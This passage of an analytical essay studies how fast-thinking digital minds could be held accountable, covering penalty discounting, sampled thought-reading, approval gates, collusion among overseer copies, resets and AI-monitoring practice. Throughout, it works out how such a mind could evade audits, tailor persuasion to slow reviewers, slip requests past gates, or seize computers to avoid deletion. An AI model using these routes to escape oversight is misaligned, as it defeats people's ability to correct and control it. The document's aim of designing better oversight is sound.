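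Large values of k look physically possible. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists computer components ten million times faster than neurons as one advantage of digital minds. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that computing is still far from its physical speed limits, but notes that fast decisions may rest on too little data and so be no better than slow ones.

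The table shows how long some ordinary intervals would last for a fast mind that never stopped running.

| Interval | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day review | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Wait between weekly meetings | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years | 190 years |
| Wait between quarterly audits | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |
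| Four-year term | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |

A power-holder that thinks 1,000 times faster than its overseers (k = 1,000) would experience the three months between quarterly audits as 250 years.

### Penalties that are centuries away

People tend to care less about a penalty the longer they have to wait for it. Suppose a fast mind discounts future penalties by 3% for each subjective year. A penalty t calendar years away then keeps this share of its force:

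0.97^(k × t)

For a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human (k = 1,000), a penalty one week away is 19 subjective years away and keeps about 56% of its force. A penalty three months away keeps about 0.05%. For a human official with the same discount rate, both penalties would keep more than 99% of their force.

Even if the fast mind were certain to be caught, deterring a $1,000 theft would take a penalty of about $1,800 if imposed a week later, and about $2 million if imposed a quarter later. Elections would deter it even less. The mind would discount the outcome of a vote one year away to less than a trillionth of its value, so the prospect of a second term worth $500,000 would not deter it from stealing a cent. Another term might be worth more to a mind that would experience it as 4,000 years, but not enough to matter, because at a 3% discount even an endless career is worth only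 about 33 times one year's benefits (1 ÷ 0.03).

These results depend heavily on why the mind discounts future penalties. It may dislike waiting, or care little about the distant future self who will be punished, and both effects would grow with subjective time. It may also discount a penalty because it might never arrive, for example if the auditor retires or a new government drops the case. That risk grows with calendar time, however fast the mind thinks. The next table shows how much force a penalty keeps at k = 1,000 under different assumptions.

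| How the mind discounts | One day away | One week away | One quarter away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% per subjective year | 92% | 56% | 0.05% |
| 1% per subjective year | 97% | 82% | 8% |
| 0.1% per subjective year | 99.7% | 98% | 78% |
| 3% per calendar year | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 3% per subjective year, but running only one hour a day | 99.7% | 98% | 73% |

Research on how people perceive time gives some reason to doubt the first row. *Escaping Paternalism*, as quoted on Econlib, reports that when a time horizon is extended from three months to a year, a 300% increase, people perceive it as only 35% longer. If every further fourfold increase also added 35%, a wait a thousand times as long would seem only about four and a half times as long. This extrapolates from months to centuries, but it suggests that a humanlike mind might not count every subjective year equally.

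Overseers could try to measure the mind's discount rate by offering it loans. A mind that thought 1,000 times as fast as they did and discounted by 3% per subjective year should be willing to pay almost 9% interest a day. It might refuse the loan, though, if it guessed why they were offering it.

They could also shorten the delay. A penalty that arrives within a day keeps at least 92% of its force in every row of the table, so it would work even if nobody knew how the mind discounts future penalties. Few courts could meet that deadline, because gathering evidence and hearing a defence take time.

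If overseers paused the mind when they opened a case, it would experience none of the wait, and the court would not have to rush. Running it for only one hour a day would cut its average k from 1,000 to about 42, as in the last row. But whoever relied on the mind would lose most of the benefit of its speed, and pausing works only if the overseers control the computer and realise in time that they need to pause it.

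### Reading one thought in a thousand

A fast mind would also find it easier to answer questions. At k = 1,000, it would have six weeks to think during a one-hour interview, and more than an hour whenever the interviewer paused for five seconds. With 19 subjective years between meetings, it could also study everything its questioners had written and prepare for each likely objection. That would violate one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, that people not know their audience's views.

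Some of this preparation might be honest self-criticism, but overseers could not tell from a polished answer whether the mind had spent those years examining its decision or inventing excuses for it.

Overseers might therefore want to read its thoughts directly. One unaided person reading at human pace could read at most 1/k of them, or 0.1% at k = 1,000, even without sleeping. At that speed, reading everything would take 4,200 people working 40 hours a week. Each would see only fragments, so they would also have to work out together whether the fragments added up to a plan.

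Even this assumes that the thoughts are readable. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that engineers could emulate a brain by copying its parts and the rules by which they interact, without understanding how they produce intelligence. Overseers might then have a perfect record of every simulated neuron without knowing what it meant. They would have to rely on what the mind wrote down, which it could tailor to its readers.

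If overseers could read the mind's thoughts, a small random sample could still be useful. Suppose they recorded everything and read 0.1% of it, chosen so that the mind could not predict which parts. If a scheme took up 1,000 separate moments of thought scattered through the record, they would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of reading at least one. If it took up only 100, the chance would be just under 10%. They would also have to recognise what they read as part of a scheme.

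If the chance of being caught were one in 1,000, deterring a $1,000 theft would take a penalty of more than $1 million, and the mind may not have that much to lose. If it discounts future benefits by 3% per subjective year, losing its position forever is no worse for it than losing about 33 years of undiscounted benefits. A one-in-1,000 chance of that loss would deter only abuses worth less than about 12 days of benefits. A more patient mind, with a discount rate of 0.1%, has more to lose, so the same chance would deter abuses worth up to a year of benefits.

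### Would the same mind return for the next audit?

Auditors and voters usually assume that someone who was honest last time is still much the same person. Suppose that an honest person in power has a 0.5% chance of becoming permanently corrupt in each year of life. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance that a human official would turn corrupt between two quarterly audits is then about 0.1%. For a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000), it is about 71%. Weekly audits would reduce the chance of corruption between audits to about 9%.

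Such drift would also make it harder for voters to tell good office-holders from bad ones. After a four-year term at k = 1,000, most of the record would be thousands of subjective years old, and voters might learn little from it about the mind now seeking another term.

A constant 0.5% may be too pessimistic. People's characters tend to become more stable with age, so a mind that had stayed honest for 200 years might be more likely to remain honest than one that had done so for two. Character may also change mainly in response to events, such as temptations and quarrels, rather than through time spent thinking. A fast mind that dealt only with ordinary people would experience few events per subjective year. If it lived among other fast minds, it could have a full social life at its own speed, and its character might change at that speed too.

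Waiting for slow people could also cause problems. Candid ratings seemed to restrain leaders in the experiments by Oc and colleagues, but those leaders received one after every round. If people rated a mind with k = 1,000 every week, it would experience about 19 years between ratings.

Overseers would also find it hard to tell whether an emulation had gone wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original brain might have. But no human brain has lived for 250 years, so if an emulated official became cruel in its third subjective century, nobody could tell whether the software had failed or the original person would have changed the same way.

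### Fast thought and slow action

These calculations cover only thinking, but much of what power-holders do happens in the physical world. A fast mayor could design a bridge in a morning, but the concrete would still take weeks to harden. She would also need surveyors, builders and perhaps the consent of people whose land the road crosses.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this mismatch by asking what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade while people kept thinking at their usual speed. It would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same calculation, the overseers of a mind with k = 1,000 would be awake for one minute a day.

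MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times the speed. It lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Institutions with fixed timetables may find it especially hard to keep up. In 2020, the FDA, the US drug regulator, held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have occurred because the FDA had to give at least 15 days' public notice. To a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000), 15 days would last about 41 years.

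But the timetable also restrained the companies, which could not sell the vaccine in America until the FDA authorised it, however fast their staff could think. Slowness is a serious weakness in an overseer that has to notice harm and stop it, because the harm continues in the meantime. It matters much less when the overseer has to approve an action before it can happen.

Overseers can enforce a requirement for prior approval without following the power-holder's thoughts. A city council can reject a bridge without knowing how the mayor designed it. If the city builds one bridge a year, the council has one plan a year to review, whether the mayor put a week or a thousand years of thought into it.

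Gates should be most useful where progress depends on slow physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. A fast mind that wanted a new drug would need laboratories and patients, and people could deny it access to either.

Dependence on other people may survive as a check, since the mind would still need engineers to maintain its hardware. It would experience a week-long strike as a 19-year wait, though it could avoid most of this if it could slow itself down. It could use the time to plan how to replace the engineers, which is how it would escape its dependence according to Emerson's theory. But the replacements would still have to read its messages, travel to the site and learn the job at ordinary speed.

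### When a gate fails

Gates are much harder to operate when the action is digital. A mind could transfer money, alter a record, break into another computer or copy itself before a person could object. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to find the fault. The software had no plan and was not hiding anything. In those 45 minutes, a mind with k = 1,000 would have the equivalent of a month to respond to whatever the staff tried.

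Engineers can put gates on digital actions too, by holding every payment or message until someone approves it, but a much faster official could produce too many to check. Suppose a human official makes 20 payments a day, which is as many as a colleague can check. An official who worked 1,000 times as fast could make 20,000, and the colleague could check only 0.1% of them. The organisation could limit payments to the number its staff can check, but then it would gain little from the official's speed.

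Competition would make such limits hard to keep. Sandberg warns that speeding things up can reduce safety when rivals are under pressure to keep pace. A bank that held every trade for a day would lose customers to one that didn't. The mind might also prefer to work where the limits are weakest. *Superintelligence 5* mentions living in a virtual world as one way for a fast mind to cope with how slow everything else seems.

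Physical action is not always a bottleneck either, because a fast mind can work through many people at once. At k = 1,000, it could hold about 1,000 ordinary conversations at the same time and give each person as much thought as a human would. Each person would act at normal speed, but together they could do a lot. If the mind's request to each person looked harmless, a gate that examined requests one at a time would let them all through.

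Even a gate that covers every action can fail if the reviewers misunderstand what they are approving. A council might have a week to read a contract, while a mayor with k = 1,000 would have had 19 years of thinking time for every week she spent writing it. Small changes to a harmful law were enough to win over many of Rehm's agents, and a fast mind would have time to try thousands of wordings and predict which one the council would accept. Councillors could refuse anything they could not fully understand in time, but they would then reject some excellent proposals.

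Overseers can make some decisions in advance. *Superintelligence 5* points out that an employee of the American retailer Target can stop someone stealing chewing gum as quickly as any individual could, because the company may have spent months or years working out its procedures. Overseers could similarly set a daily limit on payments and have software block anything above it. The software would act as fast as the mind did, but the rule could not adapt to a trick that the overseers had not foreseen. If they met once a quarter to revise it, a mind with k = 1,000 could do 250 years' worth of thinking between meetings to look for such a trick.

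## Could overseers that think equally fast do the checking?

Suppose the auditor of a mind with k = 1,000 also ran at k = 1,000. An audit every three subjective months would then take place about every two hours of calendar time. Even if the mind discounted the future by 3% per subjective year, it would discount a penalty imposed at the next audit by less than 1%.

An equally fast overseer could also read everything the mind wrote down, a job that would otherwise take thousands of people. Reading a random tenth might be enough, because it would almost certainly turn up a scheme that took 100 separate thoughts. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. If so, reading a tenth would add about a tenth to the computing bill, and reading everything would double it.

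An overseer that thinks as fast as the mind it checks would therefore solve the problems of delay and coverage, but it would still need a reason to do its job.

### Setting office-holders against each other

In *The Federalist 51*, from the same series as Hamilton's essay on term limits, Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government would not hold on their own. The branches had to restrain one another, so each needed "a will of its own". Madison wanted the members of one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and no control over their pay. Each branch's members also needed legal means of resisting the other branches and, because "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", personal motives for using them.

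Checks between branches of government do not require office-holders to be good. A senator who enjoys his own importance has a reason to stop a president from taking over the Senate's powers. But he may care more about his career. American legislators have often protected a president of their own party at the expense of Congress, because the party can do more for them.

Madison could assume that presidents, legislators and judges thought at about the same speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts a society of emulations in which some managers run faster than their workers, and each oversees more of them than a human manager could. A manager who ran eight times as fast as her staff could give eight of them her full attention at once.

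Hanson also expects short-lived copies to do auditing and police work. Such a copy could go through someone's private files, report only violations and then cease to exist. In a stricter version, each side puts a copy of itself into a sealed computing environment, which Hanson calls a "safe", and only a yes or no comes out. A city council could use a safe to check a fast mayor's confidential negotiations without learning what was in them.

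But Hanson thinks the same techniques would make strong central rulers more feasible. A ruler could think faster than her subjects and fill sensitive posts with copies of herself. Fast supervision helps the public only if the supervisors are accountable to it. Hanson derives these predictions from economics and other social science, and nobody has observed such a society.

### What would a fast overseer need?

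An overseer needs interests separate from those of the official it watches. Computing time is a form of income for a fast mind, so if the mayor's office supplied the overseer's hardware, the overseer might be as lenient as the Gujarati auditors whose clients chose and paid them. A data centre abroad would make the overseer more independent but would be less convenient. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that speed, a question and its answer would take a little over a minute of subjective time between London and New York, which is awkward for conversation but tolerable for an audit.

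The overseer also needs its own authority to impose penalties quickly, such as blocking payments or pausing the mayor. If it had to ask a person to stop her, and the person took a day to reply, a mayor with k = 1,000 would have years of her own time to finish what she was doing.

That authority carries risks. Madison considered giving the president an absolute veto over legislation, but worried that presidents would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An overseer that could switch off a mayor at will could demand favours from her. As a compromise, it could be allowed to pause her for up to a day, with human approval required for anything longer. If the pause were unjustified, the city would lose up to a day of her work, though she would not experience the pause.

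To judge how the mayor made a decision, the overseer needs access to her reasoning as well as her accounts. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This should work best between similar brains, so a copy of the mayor would be best able to read her thoughts, but it would probably also be the least independent overseer.

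Finally, ordinary people would need to be able to appoint and remove the fast overseers. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government, and treated rivalry between the branches as an additional precaution. He also distrusted guardians who were independent of society, since they might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

### Shared sympathies and shared faults

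A 2008 online debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), included a disagreement about whether copies of one mind would cooperate. Carl Shulman, another contributor, argued that copying a single person would make it easy to build cartels of unprecedented cohesion and scale. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so he doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to sustain strong cartels.

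Even so, in *The Age of Em* Hanson expects favouritism among copies of the same person to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now. The simulated groups made up of a single AI model never voted out a manager, which is consistent with that worry, though split votes could also explain the result.

Hanson's point about twins is a reasonable answer to the fear of conspiracy, but not to the problem of shared faults. Twins who detest each other may still make the same mistakes. Suppose that a shared habit of thought prevents all copies of an overseer from recognising 5% of abuses. Each copy also misses 10% of the others through lapses of attention, which differ from copy to copy. The share of abuses that n copies would all miss is

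0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

The last row of the table adds an overseer of a different origin, which catches half of the abuses that the copies cannot recognise and 90% of the rest.

| Overseers | Abuses that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 14.5% |
| Three copies | 5.1% |
| Ten copies | 5.0% |
| Three copies and one overseer of a different origin | 2.5% |

Adding seven more copies barely changes the number of missed abuses, while adding a single overseer of a different origin halves it. Extra copies could even do harm, because people might take ten matching reports as much stronger evidence than one.

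Overseers modelled on different people may not be diverse enough. In the debate, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of emulations that seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". If the cause were a defect in the emulation software, overseers copied from a dozen different people could deteriorate together, so they would need to run on different software too.

Copies may also be hard to punish. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer could save a worker's state when she was most alert, make a new copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Copies that accepted this would be far more productive than copies that tried to escape.

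Threatening to delete such an official would not deter it. A penalty would have to damage something the whole group wanted, for example by taking computing hardware away from all the copies. The other copies would then have a reason to prevent abuses, but also to hide any that had already happened. A much lower penalty for groups that reported their own members' abuses would reduce the temptation to hide them.

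### Bribes and drift

Overseers of different origins can still make deals with the official they watch. Suppose a corrupt official pays an overseer $1,000 per subjective year to keep quiet. If the overseer expects the payments to continue forever and discounts the future by 3% per subjective year, it values the deal at about $33,000. A reward for exposing the official would have to be larger than that.

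If the overseer had to move on after one subjective month, or about 44 minutes of calendar time at k = 1,000, it could expect only about $83, so a reward of $100 would be enough. Frequent rotation makes rewards much cheaper, although an official with a lot to hide could offer a larger bribe. Rewards also tempt overseers to invent scandals, so someone else would have to confirm the charge before anyone paid the reward.

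Shulman describes a form of rotation that only software could use. He imagines two countries that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty restricting dangerous technology. Joint teams, with copies from each country's lineage, inspect both countries. Each inspector has an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages have to be public and short, because short messages make it harder to hide codes. The inspectors regularly return to a saved earlier state, so that neither country has to fear they will use what they learn to help the other attack it.

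Every lineage on the team would then have to cooperate for a cover-up to work. If a team drew on five lineages and each had an independent 30% chance of joining a cover-up, all five would join about 0.2% of the time. The true risk would be higher, because an offer that tempts one lineage may well tempt the others.

Resetting inspectors also has a drawback, because an inspector that returns to a saved state forgets the official's tricks, while the official remembers how it reacted. She could try an excuse on one copy, see where it failed and use a better one on the next. Written case notes and choosing the lineage at random for each shift would both reduce this advantage.

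If nobody reset them, the overseers might gradually adopt the official's view without being bribed. In one calendar year, minds with k = 1,000 could spend a thousand subjective years mostly in each other's company. Practices that would shock an outsider might come to seem normal to all of them, and no overseer would think it was covering anything up.

In the 2008 debate, Shulman suggested that earlier saved versions of a mind could test whether later ones still had the same values. This could reveal changes in values, but not a fault present from the start. Shulman also recognised that saved copies with stable values could staff a permanent totalitarian state as easily as a liberal democracy, so what they protect depends on who chooses them.

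### The problem moves up a level

Even if the overseers stayed honest, people would still have to decide whether to trust them, and would be as slow as before. A fast overseer could prepare a persuasive report as easily as a fast mayor could.

But people might have much less to judge. Suppose a fast official makes 20,000 payments a day, and two overseers of different origins check all of them. If they disagree about one payment in a thousand, that leaves 20 disputes a day, as many payments as one person could check in the earlier example. If there were 2,000 disputes, the person could review 20 at random, but the penalties for lying would have to be heavy enough to make up for the small chance of review.

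A dispute is often easier to judge than a complete record, because each overseer has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's case. A person who cannot retrace years of thought can still check whether an invoice matches a delivery. This works less well when the overseers disagree about whether, for example, a contract is good for the city, because the person may side with the better advocate.

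Overseers that collude or share a fault may never dispute each other's decisions, so people would also need to check some payments that no overseer had questioned. If 1% of all payments were corrupt, a random sample of 20 a day would include a corrupt one on about 18% of days, and almost certainly at least once in a month. In that month, minds that think 1,000 times as fast as people (k = 1,000) would live through 83 subjective years. The sample would probably miss a single large theft.

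How long overseers serve also matters. Madison accepted that other branches might help choose judges, partly because judges with permanent appointments would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. A permanent appointment could likewise make a fast overseer independent of the official it watched, but it would also weaken the overseer's link to the people.

Yudkowsky doubted that people could stay in charge. In the debate, he thought it historically unrealistic that emulations smarter, faster and more numerous than people would let people trade them like property for more than a week of human time. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really could not imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had targeted unusually prosperous minorities.

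History doesn't settle this, because many unequal societies have also lasted for centuries. Yudkowsky was objecting to a world in which people exploited emulations, and fast minds that people treated well might be more patient. But a legal right to dismiss the overseers would do little to protect people who couldn't enforce it.

### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI companies already use some AI systems to watch others. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for AI agents inside the company: detectors that examine a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, and finally people who respond.

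In a typical monitoring setup, one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and its written reasoning about what to do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that concerning behaviour can trigger either automatic safeguards or human review.

These systems have some of what a fast overseer would need. They work at machine speed, often have access to written reasoning, and let developers block harmful actions. But they fall short on independence, because OpenAI runs both the agents and the monitoring system and decides how to respond to what the monitoring finds. This may be enough to restrain a misbehaving agent, since OpenAI has its own reasons to stop one, but it would not restrain OpenAI itself.

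Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in pre-release tests of advanced models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. Even a monitor fast enough to keep up with an agent's actions cannot read reasoning the agent never wrote down.

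## Could limits on tenure, speed and resources bind a fast mind?

A city that limits human mayors to eight years in office could set the same limit for an emulated mayor, but it would have to choose between counting calendar years and counting the mayor's subjective years. A mayor with k = 1,000 would experience 8,000 years in eight calendar years. If the city counted subjective years, she would have to leave office after 8 ÷ 1,000 of a calendar year, or just under three days.

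To enforce such a limit, someone only has to count how long she has been running and stop her when the time is up; they don't have to follow her thoughts. The table assumes that she never pauses.

| Speed-up factor (k) | How long eight subjective years last | Mayors per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 months | 1.25 |
| 100 | 29 days | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 125 |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 1,250 |

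No city could hold 125 elections a year. Voters might instead choose one emulation every four years and have engineers save its state. Five hundred copies could then serve in turn before the next election, each starting from that saved state. Shulman describes a similar arrangement for armies, bureaucracies and police forces, in which a fresh copy replaces each official after a short period of work, before the official's values can drift. Overseers could put other copies through psychological tests and staged temptations beforehand to learn what kind of official they were getting.

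Suppose, as before, that an honest mind has a 0.5% chance of becoming permanently corrupt in each subjective year. A mayor who stayed in office for a whole calendar year at k = 1,000 would almost certainly become corrupt. If a fresh copy took over every eight subjective years, about five of the year's 125 mayors would become corrupt, and those five would have an average of about a day and a half of calendar time left in office. But copies share faults, so if one gives in to a temptation, the others may too.

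A copy would also be an ideal successor for a mayor who wanted to keep control. Versteeg and colleagues found that presidents who tried to rule through a chosen successor usually failed, but a copy would start with the same aims as the original. If a term limit is meant to give rivals a chance, it has to cover every copy of the same person.

### What would the next copy need to know?

Replacing the mayor every three days would lose eight years of experience each time. Handover notes could save some of it. Reading them for a subjective month would take each new copy about 1% of her term.

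People could read the notes too. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for seven hours a day could read about 300,000 words in three days. If the city limited the notes to that length, one person could read everything each mayor passed to the next. The notes might still contain a flattering account of a bad decision, or instructions that only another copy would understand.

Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what a task requires. Overseers could let a copy serve for a subjective year, test her, and start later copies from that point. Those copies would keep her experience, along with any change in her character that the tests had missed. If overseers did this repeatedly, small changes could add up to the drift they were trying to prevent.

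### Every term would be the last

Each copy would know from the start that she could not serve again, so the final-term problem would apply to her whole time in office. If the city deleted her afterwards, she would have no later career to protect and no prison to fear. She would have little use for stolen money, unless she wanted it for someone else. But a mayor who cared about her own survival would want to avoid deletion. Deleting mayors might reduce theft while giving them a strong reason to take over the computers, the kind of takeover Hamilton feared from ambitious presidents.

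The city could instead let each mayor retire and live at human speed, with a pension that she would lose if investigators later found she had abused her office. This would also solve much of the problem of slow courts. Suppose a mayor steals on her first day and a court punishes her one calendar year later. If she ran at k = 1,000 throughout, the punishment would come 1,000 subjective years after the theft. If she slowed to human speed after her term, it would come after only about nine, with eight spent in office and one in retirement. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the penalty would keep 76% of its force.

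But pensions would become expensive. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a retired mayor running at human speed costs a thousandth as much as the mayor in office. The city would gain 125 retired mayors a year, so after eight years running them all would cost as much as running the current mayor.

### Is it wrong to reset a mind?

Deletion would be cheaper, but if emulations matter morally, it might amount to killing 125 people a year. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes an article in which Anders Sandberg asks when it would be acceptable to kill or revive an emulation, and whether ending one copy matters less if others remain.

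Shulman mentions several reasons why some people might accept it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than being the same individual. On such views, replacing someone with a copy made the night before may be no worse than their waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

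These comparisons give less support to resetting a mayor after eight years. The machine's copy would remember everything up to the journey, and the partygoer loses only one evening. The mayor would lose friendships, projects and perhaps convictions formed since the state was saved.

Consent might help justify deletion. Shulman expects that some emulations would agree to be deleted to keep their values from drifting, as a soldier may accept death for her country. But he also describes how experiments on copies could strengthen this willingness. Consent that an employer had produced in this way would be a poor justification for deleting a mind.

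A mayor whose overseers can reset her has almost no power over her own existence, even though she runs a city. In 2022, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski examined how emulated minds would be vulnerable and what might protect them. One cautious option is to store each former mayor's state instead of deleting it. People could run her again if they later decided that deletion was wrong, and investigators could question her about decisions she made in office. But they would have to decide whether it was right to wake her only for questioning.

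### Running slower, or waiting for a review

Slowing a mind down avoids some of these objections because the mind need not lose any memories. At k = 10, the wait between quarterly audits would be long for a mayor, but human institutions sometimes manage waits that long.

Early hardware might itself limit how fast a mind could run. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This safety advantage shrinks as processors get faster.

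Overseers could also let a mind think at full speed but pause it until they had finished reviewing its work. If they need r hours of review for each hour it thinks, its average speed relative to a person is

1 ÷ (1/k + r)

Suppose people need six minutes to review each hour of thinking, so r is 0.1. A mind with k = 1,000 would average 9.9 times human speed. Raising k to 10,000 would increase that only to 9.99, because the mind would spend nearly all its time paused. If people instead spent one hour reviewing every 1,000 hours of thinking, the mind with k = 1,000 would average 500 times human speed. Anyone relying on the mind would therefore have a strong reason to shorten reviews.

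Competitors would add to that pressure. Shulman argues that emulations would compete for rented hardware until their wages barely covered the rent. A group that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the others, so a company that slowed its emulations might not survive unless rules made its rivals slow theirs too.

Countries could face the same problem. Shulman thinks an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks. If one country's economy doubled every month and reviews slowed another's to doubling every two months, after a year the first would be 4,096 times its original size and the second 64 times. Nobody knows whether such growth is possible, but much smaller differences could persuade a government to drop its speed limit. Shulman expects competition to win in the end unless some form of global government can control it.

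A speed limit could be useful even if it lasted only until people found something better. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI.

### Amodei's waiting period

AI companies are already debating pauses, though for systems that are not brain emulations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

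A sixty-day testing period gives human testers the same amount of time however fast the model works. If they ran a humanlike mind with k = 1,000 without a break, it would live through 164 years before starting work, with ample time to figure out what they wanted to see. They would do better to run it only during tests.

A required wait before a developer deploys a model internally can end after a fixed time or when the developer has met some condition. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) favours a fixed number of calendar days, starting when the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. The auditor could allow early use only in an emergency, and only for a single named version. A fixed period removes the developer's reason to hurry the testers, but it may end before the testers understand their findings. Waiting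 until the testers are satisfied avoids this problem but lets them stall.

The proposed wait might slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

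Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two analyses share a forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He also thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China.

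Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety with pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the company's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

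Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial". It may well be, since American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland's group estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. A delay can therefore set a company back considerably against its competitors while doing little for safety.

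### A safeguard or a barrier to rivals?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks argues large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

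The second part of this objection is weaker because, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The first part is stronger, since a start-up that caught up with the leaders would have to pay for risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators just as it became a serious rival. The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for the leaders, because it would keep them from using their newest models immediately. Its effect on competition would depend on whether a company that was catching up also had to wait.

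In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A company can shorten a wait that it imposes on itself. VandeHei and Allen note that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

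The same article describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI that more closely resembles a cap on k. They want shared limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Speed is easier to measure than intelligence, so a limit on k might be easier to enforce. But a slower mind could outwit its overseers if it reasoned better than they did.

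### What even a fast mind needs

People can deny a mind electricity, chips, repairs, legal permission to operate or human labor for work machines cannot do, however fast it thinks.

Withholding resources works best when it takes effect at once. If her data centre had fuel for 48 hours, a mayor with k = 1,000 would have five and a half subjective years to respond to a power cut. She could also foresee a dispute and build up reserves. A council could limit this by paying for her computing one day at a time and controlling the backup generators itself.

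Over the longer term, what matters is how quickly she can replace her suppliers. Suppose that planning a new power supply takes p years of thought and building it takes b calendar years. The total wait is then

p/k + b

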